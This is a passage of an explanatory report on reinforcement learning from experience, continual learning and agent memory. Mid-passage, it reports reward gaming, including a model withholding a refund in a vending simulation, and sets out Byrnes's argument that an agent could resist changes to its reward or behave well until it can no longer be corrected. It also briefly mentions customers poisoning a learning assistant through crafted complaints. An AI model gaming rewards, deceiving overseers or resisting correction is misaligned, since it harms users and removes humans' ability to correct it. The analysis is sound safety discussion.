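Even if credit were shared out better, the model would still be practising on exercises that people had chosen. Silver and Sutton proposed a larger change in April 2025. They described an earlier "era of simulation", in which programs such as AlphaZero mastered chess and Go, games with fixed rules and a clear winner. The "era of human data" then produced language models, which can handle a much wider range of tasks but depend on what people already know. They argued that the best human data in subjects such as mathematics and programming will soon run out, and that it cannot contain discoveries nobody has made.

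Their main recent example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks whether a proof is valid.

Silver and Sutton expected agents in the "era of experience" to differ from language models in four ways. An agent would operate over one long stream of events instead of many short conversations. A health assistant, for instance, could follow a user's sleep and exercise for months and adapt its advice to the results. An agent would also act on the world directly, by running software or operating a telescope or robotic arm, as well as writing text for people.

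The agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. If an expert judges a cake recipe only by reading it, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert fails to appreciate, but it can if the reward depends on whether people enjoyed the cake.

Finally, the agent would not have to reason in human terms. Silver and Sutton pointed out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by making predictions and checking them. An agent could do the same with a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and it might find more efficient ways to think than human language.

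The proposal makes the credit assignment problem harder. An agent that teaches Spanish and is rewarded according to an exam three months later gets one result for a much longer chain of actions than any maths solution. Silver and Sutton knew that long streams of experience would need new methods, which they hoped to develop by reviving older RL ideas, including value functions and world models. Their paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiment of its own. AlphaProof is also an unusually favourable case, since a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty, and no similar check exists for health advice.

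### Sutton's case against language models

AlphaProof started from human proofs, and the April paper described existing technology as a strong enough foundation. In September, Sutton was much less willing to build on language models. The phrase "dead end" comes from Patel's title for the interview, while Sutton's own argument was about what these models learn.

Sutton said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas intelligence requires predicting what will happen. A person who expects one thing and sees another is surprised and learns from it. A language model in use may be able to produce a prediction, but its weights do not change when events turn out differently. Sutton also thought that intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next token does not count as one because it has no effect on the world. Without a goal, there is no right or wrong thing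 to say, so nothing can correct the model.

Patel replied that a model which had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is a special case because a computer can work out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This exception weakens his general claim that language models lack a goal, which fits pre-training but not a coding agent that RL has rewarded for making tests pass. Silver and Sutton had already listed agents that run code and observe the results among the signs that a transition was under way.

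Sutton has a better answer to the problem of how little information rewards carry. When Patel asked whether they are enough to teach an agent a job, Sutton said that an agent should learn from everything it observes. His design has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates progress, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model of the world that predicts what each action will do. Every action then tests a prediction, so the agent can learn from it even if the reward is months away. The policy-gradient formula above, by contrast, sums only over the tokens that the model produced. The error messages and files that an agent reads therefore affect its later choices, but it doesn't learn to predict them.

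Sutton bases his doubts about building on language models on the history of AI. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) called the essay "a bit of biblical text" for language-model researchers. Sutton thinks language models are a mixed case because they use enormous computing power but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, although many people take them as proof of his argument. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

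Patel kept asking why researchers could not start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton said they could in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it and lose to people who don't. If so, the obstacle is researchers' habits, and the combination might still work.

### Ghosts and animals

Sutton takes animals as his model. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that infants learn by trying things, not by imitation.

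Karpathy objected that animals do not start from nothing. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, and it cannot have learned that by trial and error. Most of that ability came from evolution, which nobody knows how to repeat on a computer. Engineers can give a model a comparable head start by training it to imitate internet text, which is why he called pre-training "crappy evolution". He called the result a "ghost", a purely digital imitation of people, rather than an animal. Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

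Patel pointed out a flaw in the comparison. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to describe every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, but answered that pre-training gives models general procedures as well as knowledge.

His practical argument follows from how RL works and does not depend on the comparison. If an untrained network solved a problem once in a million attempts, it would need about three million attempts to get the three successes that Karpathy's model gets in 100. Pre-training raises the success rate enough that RL has successes to reinforce. His early web agent had failed because it lacked pre-training.

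AlphaZero is a counterexample, because it learned Go without any human games and became stronger than the version that had studied them. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy replied that Go is a closed game with fixed rules. He also conceded to Sutton that leading language models have no single clean algorithm that one could let loose on the world, and that the field may be doing too much refining and not enough exploring.

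Karpathy has the stronger position on starting with pre-training, because the agents that customers were paying for in 2025, such as Claude Code and Codex, began that way. Sutton may still be right about what should come next, and Karpathy also wanted to make the ghosts more like animals over time.

### When the reward is the wrong one

An agent that learns from consequences will pursue whatever its reward measures. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agreed with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will learn mainly by RL, but he thought their plan for controlling it would fail.

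Under that plan, a user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn data on heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. Byrnes replied that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or improve the sleep figures by drugging the user. Researchers call this specification gaming. Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" is a real but harmless example. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 withheld a refund for the sake of its bank balance, and Silver and Sutton list profit among the signals that could serve as rewards.

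The other danger Byrnes described, goal misgeneralization, would remain even with a better reward. An agent that plans ahead usually compares plans using its value function, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. The value function and the reward agree in situations like those in training but may differ in new ones. Byrnes compared this to people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would feel rewarding, but they have learned to value other things and do not want the drug to change what they value. An agent might likewise resist its programmers' attempts to change its reward.

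Silver and Sutton had already discussed badly chosen rewards in their paper. They proposed letting users' feedback adjust the reward while the agent is learning, so that signs of human concern would change the goal before the agent did great harm. People similarly revise the targets they set each other after someone finds a way to meet them without doing what was intended. Silver and Sutton added that physical experiments take time, which might limit how fast such agents could improve themselves, and admitted that perfect alignment was not guaranteed.

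Byrnes accepts that finding and correcting faults works now and will keep working for some time. He expects this approach to fail once an agent can foresee that its programmers would switch it off or edit it, because the agent could then behave well until they could no longer correct it. He also thinks today's language models act decently mostly because they imitate people. If he is right, replacing human data with experience would remove a safeguard along with the limits of human data.

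A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that companies may have to solve specification gaming anyway before they can build extremely capable systems. Byrnes expected companies to fix cheating by models such as OpenAI's o3 without any new ideas. According to another comment, such fixes can work in every case that developers test and then fail in more extreme ones. So the disagreement is over whether serious faults will appear while people can still correct them. Specification gaming has happened many times, while Byrnes's prediction of a patient, deceptive agent rests mainly on reasoning about systems that nobody had built.

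### New companies

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Era of Experience*, a March 2026 blog post, the company's first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, the most any European startup had raised at that stage.

Sutton has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. According to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they aim to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning while in use and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain needs. Sutton mentions on the podcast that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day, so his appearance was partly a sales pitch.

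He sounded more conciliatory there than he had in September 2025, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". But he called it "a big mistake" to train models on synthetic data, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, objected that several newer self-driving companies had trained their cars mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He wants agents to build their own simulators and correct them from experience.

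But real experience is slow. AlphaProof could produce 100 million proofs because each one took only computer time, but Silver and Sutton noted that no one can finish a drug trial overnight. If the result of an agent's work comes in once a quarter, 100 attempts would take one agent 25 years. A hundred copies could make those attempts in one quarter, but someone would have to combine what they learned. Sutton told Patel that sharing knowledge between copies would be a huge saving, but he was not sure that a copy that had learned something very new could be merged back into the original without corrupting it.

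## Continual learning

Continual learning means gaining lasting skill from experience after deployment. Karpathy and Patel both concluded that agents lack this ability. Sutton and Javed want a model that keeps learning while people use it.

### Monday's correction and Friday's work

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to draft replies to complaints. On Monday a customer writes angrily about a lost parcel, and the assistant's draft apologizes for the shop's mistake. The manager explains that the customer typed the wrong address, and rewrites the reply to offer help without accepting blame. On Friday another customer complains angrily that his kettle has stopped working, and mentions that he has been washing it in the dishwasher. A new employee who understood Monday's correction would know how to answer without being told anything about kettles. The assistant has learned in the same sense if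 it gets Friday's reply right in a new session and still does the rest of its work as well as before.

People often confuse continual learning with learning within one context window. If the kettle complaint arrived ten minutes after the correction, in the same conversation, the assistant would probably handle it well, but in Friday's new session it would no longer have the manager's explanation.

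The assistant could also store a note, such as "do not apologize if the customer gave the wrong address". It would then deal correctly with another wrong address on Friday. But the note does not cover kettles, so for those the assistant would have to rely on the same judgement that failed on Monday.

Periodic retraining by the developer also differs from continual learning. A new version of the model might handle complaints better in general, but the developer decides what it is trained on. A manager who corrects the model on Monday cannot tell whether the correction had any effect, and cannot expect one by Friday.

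*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines continual learning more broadly, mainly by whether a change persists after the model has answered a query. This includes changes to notes and stored procedures outside the model, so some agents already learn continually by that standard. The Friday test does not require the weights to change either, so an assistant could pass it by keeping notes if they made it better at cases they did not mention.

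### Why an employer would want it

Patel set out the problem in a June 2025 essay on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, but his main complaint was that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, and he had no way to give a model that kind of practice.

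Patel compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student leaves after the first mistake, and the teacher writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never played before. Better notes would not teach any of them to play. Patel did see models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model made better suggestions for the next paragraph, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries did not reliably preserve what a model had learned, and Claude Code sometimes undid an optimization because the summary had left out the reason for it.

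Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that the even-odds date should be the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected more specifically that people learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which RL could imitate. Models need more examples than people do and are worse at judging their own work, but he saw these as differences of degree. He suspected that simple fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples) with a little RL would fix the models' problems with Patel's podcast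 tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He added that agents usually failed at programming for other reasons.

Greenblatt's last point limits Patel's argument without refuting it. An agent that cannot learn on the job can still do work whose requirements fit in a brief, but it is a poor substitute for an editor whose value comes from months of learning one person's taste.

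In October Karpathy extended his comparison with sleep, suggesting that sleep transfers some of the day's context into the brain's weights. He imagined a similar stage in which a model would review the day's events, generate practice material from them and train on it. The shop's assistant, for example, might spend Monday night writing replies to invented complaints, some of them the shop's fault and some not. Karpathy suggested that each user might have a separate set of changes to only a small part of the model's weights.

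Sutskever made continual learning part of the goal. He told Patel that the term AGI had misled people, because a human "is not an AGI". People have basic skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on learning as they go. He pictured a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. A company would deploy this learner before it could do the job, and the deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel pointed out that copies could learn different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. One model might then do every job without further advances in research.

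### Why new lessons damage old ones

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys abilities the model already had. A model with only two weights can show how this happens. Suppose it calculates how much a reply should apologize, from 0 to 1, by adding one weight if the customer is angry and another if the shop is at fault. Both weights start at 0.5.

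| State of the model | Weight for anger | Weight for fault | Angry customer, shop at fault (should be 1) | Angry customer, shop not at fault (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on Monday's case alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on both cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On Monday the shop was not at fault, so only the weight for anger contributed to the error, and training reduces it to 0. The model now gets Monday's case right but apologizes too little when the shop is to blame. Weights of 0 for anger and 1 for fault would get both cases right, but training on Monday's case alone does not change the weight for fault.

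In a language model, many weights contribute to several unrelated abilities. Hou and colleagues describe experiments on models with one to seven billion weights in which repeated fine-tuning damaged factual knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, especially in the larger models. Some of the loss is easier to reverse than it looks, because a model may keep the knowledge but stop applying it properly to the task.

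The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, as in the last row of the table. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) tested it on a model with two billion weights that manages computing resources. After several rounds of training without replay, the model did no better than a program that copied the answer from the most similar training example. With replay, it came close to a model trained on everything at once. But replay requires keeping the old examples, which may be private, and a business adapting another company's model usually never had them.

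### Changing fewer weights

Karpathy's small set of changes for each user could be a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The weights in one layer of a model form a grid, which might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this grid W alone and trains two thin ones, B and A, so that the layer uses

W + B × A

If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, training changes only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the full matrix contains. A company could keep one large model and load the right small addition for each customer. It could also remove the addition to get the original model back.

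The model can still forget while the addition is in place. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught models new facts and then retested them on older general-knowledge questions. The models' scores on these questions fell by 89% after fine-tuning all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. A likely reason is that B × A affects the layer's output on every input, even when the new facts are irrelevant.

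Their own method cut the loss to 11% while teaching the model as many new facts. It uses a model with memory layers, which contain many slots and activate only a few for any piece of text. Training changes only the slots that the new fact activates much more than ordinary text does. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to existing models and again found little forgetting, whereas fine-tuning all the weights badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

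*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that much of the damage occurs in the weights that set how readily the model produces each token. The weights for tokens that rarely appear in the new training text were the worst affected. A one-line change to the training procedure prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, without using any old data. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%.

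These methods mostly show that a model can take in new text or facts while forgetting less of what it knew before. In the shop example, that would be like the assistant learning the new returns policy without forgetting how to write English. This ability is necessary, but it would not by itself improve the assistant's judgement about blame.

### A model as its own teacher

The best results on skill come from self-distillation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training adjusts it to reduce

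D( student's probabilities given the question ‖ teacher's probabilities given the question and the expert's answer )

where D measures how much the two sets of token probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. In the shop, the manager's rewritten reply would be the expert's answer. The assistant would learn to write without it as it writes when it can see it.

The model forgets less because it never has to imitate someone else's wording. In one test, the teacher's probabilities were about half as far from the original model's as the probabilities of a model trained to imitate the expert answers directly.

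Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to train a model with seven billion weights on science questions, then on choosing software tools, then on medical reasoning. The model improved at each task and kept what it had learned, whereas a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill once training moved on to the next. When they tested models of different sizes on the science questions, self-distillation scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning at three billion weights, but four points higher at seven billion and seven points higher at 14 billion.

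The method takes about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and needs expert answers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work. A manager who corrects one reply provides only one example, and nobody has shown that one example is enough.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that needs no expert. The teacher receives feedback on an attempt, such as an error message, which is more like what an agent gets at work. When training a model on new programming problems, the method balanced learning and forgetting better than a standard form of RL.

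A broader comparison is less favourable to self-distillation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on a model with eight billion weights. A version of self-distillation was the only method that left every score at or above its starting level after the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn. But the same method did badly when facts on Wikipedia changed from month to month, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. An automatic procedure for rewriting the model's instructions scored highest on the changed facts, but it reached only 0.24 and also lowered the score on unchanged facts.

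A real job involves both kinds of change. The shop's assistant has to get better at judging blame and also stop using the old refund limit when the manager announces a new one. No method in the comparison was good at everything.

### Learning during use

All these methods train a model and then put it back to work. In test-time training, the model instead updates some of its weights while it processes a text. The comparison of eight methods included a version that reset the weights after every input, so the model did not build up new skills. With that version, the shop's assistant might adapt to Monday's complaint and still start Tuesday with the weights it had before.

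Google researchers announced a more ambitious design, Nested Learning, in November 2025. It treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Some change with almost every input and others much more slowly, so a recent lesson doesn't have to overwrite an old one right away. Their experimental model, Hope, did well at predicting text and finding information in long documents, but those tests don't measure whether a model gets better at a job over several months.

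*CLaaS* (2026) is closer to what the shop needs. The system updates a model's weights using feedback on what the model did in deployment, and reuses earlier experiences in later updates.

In November 2026, two groups had models edit weights directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that GPT-6 Astra repaired a known fault in a far smaller model, raising the smaller model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. Two weeks later, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own. The model could examine graded answers to practice problems and try out changes before submitting one. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

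That is an improvement in skill, but every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and nobody had independently repeated the result.

The strongest evidence from 2026 that a model can keep adding skills comes from models with seven or eight billion weights, and the test on a single skill used models with up to 14 billion. Karpathy put the leading models at about a trillion weights, some 70 times the largest model tested. It is hard to predict results at that size because, as models grew, ordinary fine-tuning caused more forgetting but self-distillation worked better.

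### Whether the weights have to change

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI might not need continual learning to transform the economy. He argued that training on a very wide range of tasks gives a model many skills before it starts a job, and that it can pick up the rest from text in its context window. A million words of such text would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought these two methods "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he was not sure. He thought they would bring in trillions of dollars either way.

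Amodei cited programming as evidence. New engineers may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it at the start of each session. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs is already in the files, whereas nobody has written down everything a video editor knows about Patel's taste.

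In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel had already questioned broad training, arguing that if developers were close to building a system that learned like a person, they would not need to train so many skills into it beforehand. But a company can train a skill once and give it to every copy of a model, so the practice may make commercial sense even if it is a sign that the models don't learn well.

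For facts, reading can work at least as well as changing the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several ways of teaching a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended:

| Method | All details correct | Correct on questions that used the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
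| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Reading the right article, with no change to the weights | 91% | 100% |

The last method had an advantage because the researchers always supplied the right article. Inc. Russia reports a similar pattern for Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that trains models on invented news. Synapse beat rival training methods, but looking things up was still better for exact figures.

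An assistant with a long context could also pass the Friday test. If it handles 200 complaints a day at 500 tokens each, the week comes to 500,000 tokens, so on Friday it could still read Monday's correction and everything since. But a million-token context window would be full after ten working days, and six months of work would need about 12.5 million tokens. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel quoted for Llama 3, that is four terabytes of working data for one assistant, although newer designs can use less.

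Patel also raised reports that models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei answered that companies could train models on longer texts, and that storing and serving them was an engineering problem, not a research problem. He still saw a "good chance" that the industry would solve continual learning itself within a year or two. He gave about even odds that an AI system as good as an editor with six months' experience would arrive in one to three years.

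The ability to keep learning might also emerge from training. During pre-training, a model learns to use its context window without anyone programming it to. Patel asked Karpathy whether RL over many connected sessions could similarly teach a model to write to an external memory or fine-tune itself. Karpathy doubted it, because a model always restarts from the same point with an empty context window. His objection is strong if nothing carries over between sessions. RL could reward a model for making good use of a memory or a way to change its weights, but developers would have to build one of these first.

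Some evidence suggests that written guidance can improve skill as well as knowledge. In the comparison of eight methods, an agent carried out chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Guidance drawn from its earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing any weights. On ten-step chains, its success rate was close to zero with or without the guidance.

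Coding agents are evidence for Amodei's view, but they do not show whether a model with fixed weights can replace an employee whose skill is hard to put into words. This is partly because researchers have mostly compared techniques over only a few rounds of training. A fair test would give the same six months of corrections to a model with a long context, a model that keeps notes, and a model whose weights are updated.

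### Releasing a model that keeps changing

Early in 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues wrote that AI systems remain static after deployment. As far as is publicly known, no developer has since let each person's use update a leading model's weights.

If a developer released a model that kept learning after launch, its pre-launch safety tests would cover only the model as it was at launch. Developers now test one set of weights, and every customer uses that set. A model that learned from each customer would become thousands of different models, and even harmless lessons could make some of them less safe. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model on a series of new tasks weakened its earlier safety training as well as its general abilities.

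The developer would need to repeat the safety tests after updates and keep earlier versions so it could undo a bad update. It would also have to control who can teach the model, since a customer who learned how the assistant worked might write complaints designed to make it give refunds more readily. Pooling lessons between shops, as Patel imagined, would require further checks, because one shop's private information or bad habits could spread to the others.

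Testing every update would be expensive. If 100,000 shops updated their assistants every night and each update had to pass a 1,000-question test, the developer would have to check 100 million answers a night. The researchers whose model edited its own weights want a person to approve every model made this way, The Rio Times reports. That is practical for a few laboratory sessions, but approving 100,000 models a night would not be.

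## Durable memory

An agent can remember things between sessions without any change to its weights. A program outside the model stores text from one session and puts some of it into the context window of a later one. Developers can then test a single set of weights and still give every customer an agent with its own memory. Customers can also read and correct the stored text, which is much easier than correcting weights.

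These systems rely on Karpathy's contrast between hazy recollection and working memory. For Llama 3, Patel compares 0.07 bits per training token with 320 kilobytes per token in context. This comparison exaggerates how much more the model gets from text it is reading. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so one token can convey at most 17 bits. The 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, store the results of calculations on that token so that the model doesn't have to repeat them.

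The figure of 0.07 bits is also an average. A model may be able to recite a famous speech that appeared thousands of times in its training text, yet have stored nothing about a company's refund rules. The comparison also leaves out how long the information lasts and how much storage space it needs. The weights are permanent and shared by all users, whereas each session needs its own working data, which the system normally discards afterwards. At 320 kilobytes per token, the working data for about 440,000 tokens take up as much space as all 70 billion weights.

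### A task that lasts four days

Suppose an agent is arranging a conference. On Monday the organizer asks for a venue for 80 people that costs no more than £12,000, and mentions that one speaker uses a wheelchair. On Tuesday the agent collects 30 quotes. On Wednesday the organizer raises the number of guests to 110, and on Thursday she tells the agent to book.

The simplest approach is to keep all four days in one context window. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. Sparse attention reduces the computation by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, which a faster calculation can select. With 2,000 comparisons per token, a text of 500,000 tokens would need about 1 billion comparisons instead of 125 billion.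 But if that calculation leaves out the remark about the wheelchair, the model will choose a venue without using it, even though it is still in the context window.

When the window is nearly full, the harness can ask the model for a summary and continue from it, which is called compaction. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of the company's advice, Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and drop redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. On Tuesday evening, the conference agent might write "find a venue for 80 people under £12,000" and leave out the need for wheelchair access. The model writes the next summary from this one, so it can't restore the missing detail. If each summary had a 90% chance of preserving a given detail, that detail would have a 59% chance of surviving five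 summaries.

A gentler method, which Anthropic calls tool-result clearing, removes old results that the agent can fetch again but keeps a record of each request. The agent could drop the 30 quotations this way and reopen the few it needs.

The agent could also keep notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that Claude can create, read, update and delete, and that persists between sessions. A note such as "step-free access required" would survive any number of summaries. But the agent has to recognize on Monday that the remark is worth writing down, and open the file on Thursday. If it adds "110 guests" on Wednesday without deleting "80 guests", the file will contain two conflicting guest counts.

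The last method stores every message in a database and retrieves a few when the agent needs them. A program converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A search for the number of guests would find both 80 and 110, and similarity alone does not show which is newer. A search for venue requirements might miss the organizer's remark about the wheelchair, since it was about a speaker.

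### Accuracy in long contexts

A larger context window would spare the agent some of this, but models use long texts less well than short ones. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every model was less accurate on the longer ones. Most also made up answers more often when asked about things the documents did not mention. The rate of made-up answers rose from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B.

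Length may not be the main reason models lose accuracy in long contexts. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 126,473 trials on five small models that varied the context's content while keeping its length the same. With neutral filler, four of the models stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one did up to 32,000. Adding one statement that gave a rival value for the item in question multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. The share of the model's attention on the right evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, compared with 2% to 8% for length.

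If this holds for larger models, the 30 quotations would do the conference agent less harm than the two guest numbers. But the largest model tested had only three billion weights, and looking up one value is much simpler than planning an event.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that clearing old material from an agent's context helps. On an internal set of search tasks, clearing improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool raised the gain to 39%. In a 100-turn web search task, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have exceeded the context window.

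### Tests of memory over many sessions

The best-known test of memory in chat assistants is LongMemEval, which has 500 questions. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes two versions, one with about 115,000 tokens over 50 sessions and one with 1.5 million tokens over 500. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others require the assistant to combine information from different sessions, work out when something happened or notice that a fact has changed. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85% and points out that every answer is something a person literally said in the conversation.

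*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory methods using three models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. On LoCoMo, an older test with conversations of about 16,000 tokens, giving the model the whole history was the second-best method for all three models. On LongMemEval, which has much longer histories, the same method scored 0.11 to 0.19 out of 1. A system that stored facts as a graph of linked people and things scored 0.54 to 0.67 but took about three minutes per question.

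These scores are not very precise. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *DolphinBench*, cite an audit that found errors in the answer key for 99 of 1,540 LoCoMo questions. The audit also found that an automatic grader accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong answers. *Memanto* (2026) adds that as context windows grow, the tests increasingly measure how well the model reasons rather than how well the memory system works.

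For a successor test, *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded agents using shopping, forum and office websites. They then wrote 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer, such as what usually goes wrong on a particular form. The recorded histories contain 25 million or 115 million tokens, far more than a context window holds. Without the history, the best of the leading models answered 14% correctly.

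The strongest method using standard retrieval scored 48.5%. OpenAI's Codex scored 69.3% when given the histories as files to search, and 72.5% when also given instructions and search tools designed for the task. An agent that can search again after reading the results evidently finds more than a single lookup does, although Codex took about three minutes per question. Both versions of Codex scored lowest, at roughly 45% to 59%, on questions about recurring problems, which are probably what an employer most wants a colleague to remember.

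### Using a memory without a prompt

In one DolphinBench task, Morgan mentions in January that she still goes to Blue Bottle when she is out early enough. Much later she writes, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The agent has to realize that her old remark determines where to place the order. If it were asked "which café does Morgan like?", it would be clear that there was something to look up.

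The benchmark has 600 such tasks, based on simulated histories of three office workers over several years. Rathi and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could complete twice when given the relevant messages and failed twice without them. The best agent completed 70.67% of the tasks. It combined GPT-5.6-Luna with a memory system from Mem0, the company that wrote the benchmark. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5 with its built-in memory, completed 26.33%. Choosing the tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna may have favoured that model, but the low score is still a warning that an agent with a memory feature may not use it when it should.

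Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested memory of facts that change, such as a refund that a customer renegotiates in a later session. Systems that used database retrieval succeeded 30% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of work, while systems that rewrote a summary after each session succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Rewriting a summary can lose details, as with the wheelchair, but here it helped because the new value replaced the old one. Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested only on customer support, scored 75% with retrieval and 100% with summaries.

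Retrieval gave GPT-4.1 mini the current value in 55 trials, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number may be slightly higher than 30, because the automatic check missed some cases in which the agent used the value in a different format.

Retrieving more entries from memory can also make an agent perform worse. Huang and colleagues found that extra entries helped models answer questions but could hurt their performance in simulated household tasks, where each action depends on what the agent has just observed. Measurements on one model suggested that the extra text drew its attention away from the current situation.

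### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version saved facts during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced. It used a background process called dreaming, which reviews old chats and selects what to keep. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that an update in January 2026 made ChatGPT better at finding specific details and showed users which chat an answer came from.

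OpenAI released a new version of dreaming in June 2026. It also updates memories as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's internal tests:

| Test | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
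| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

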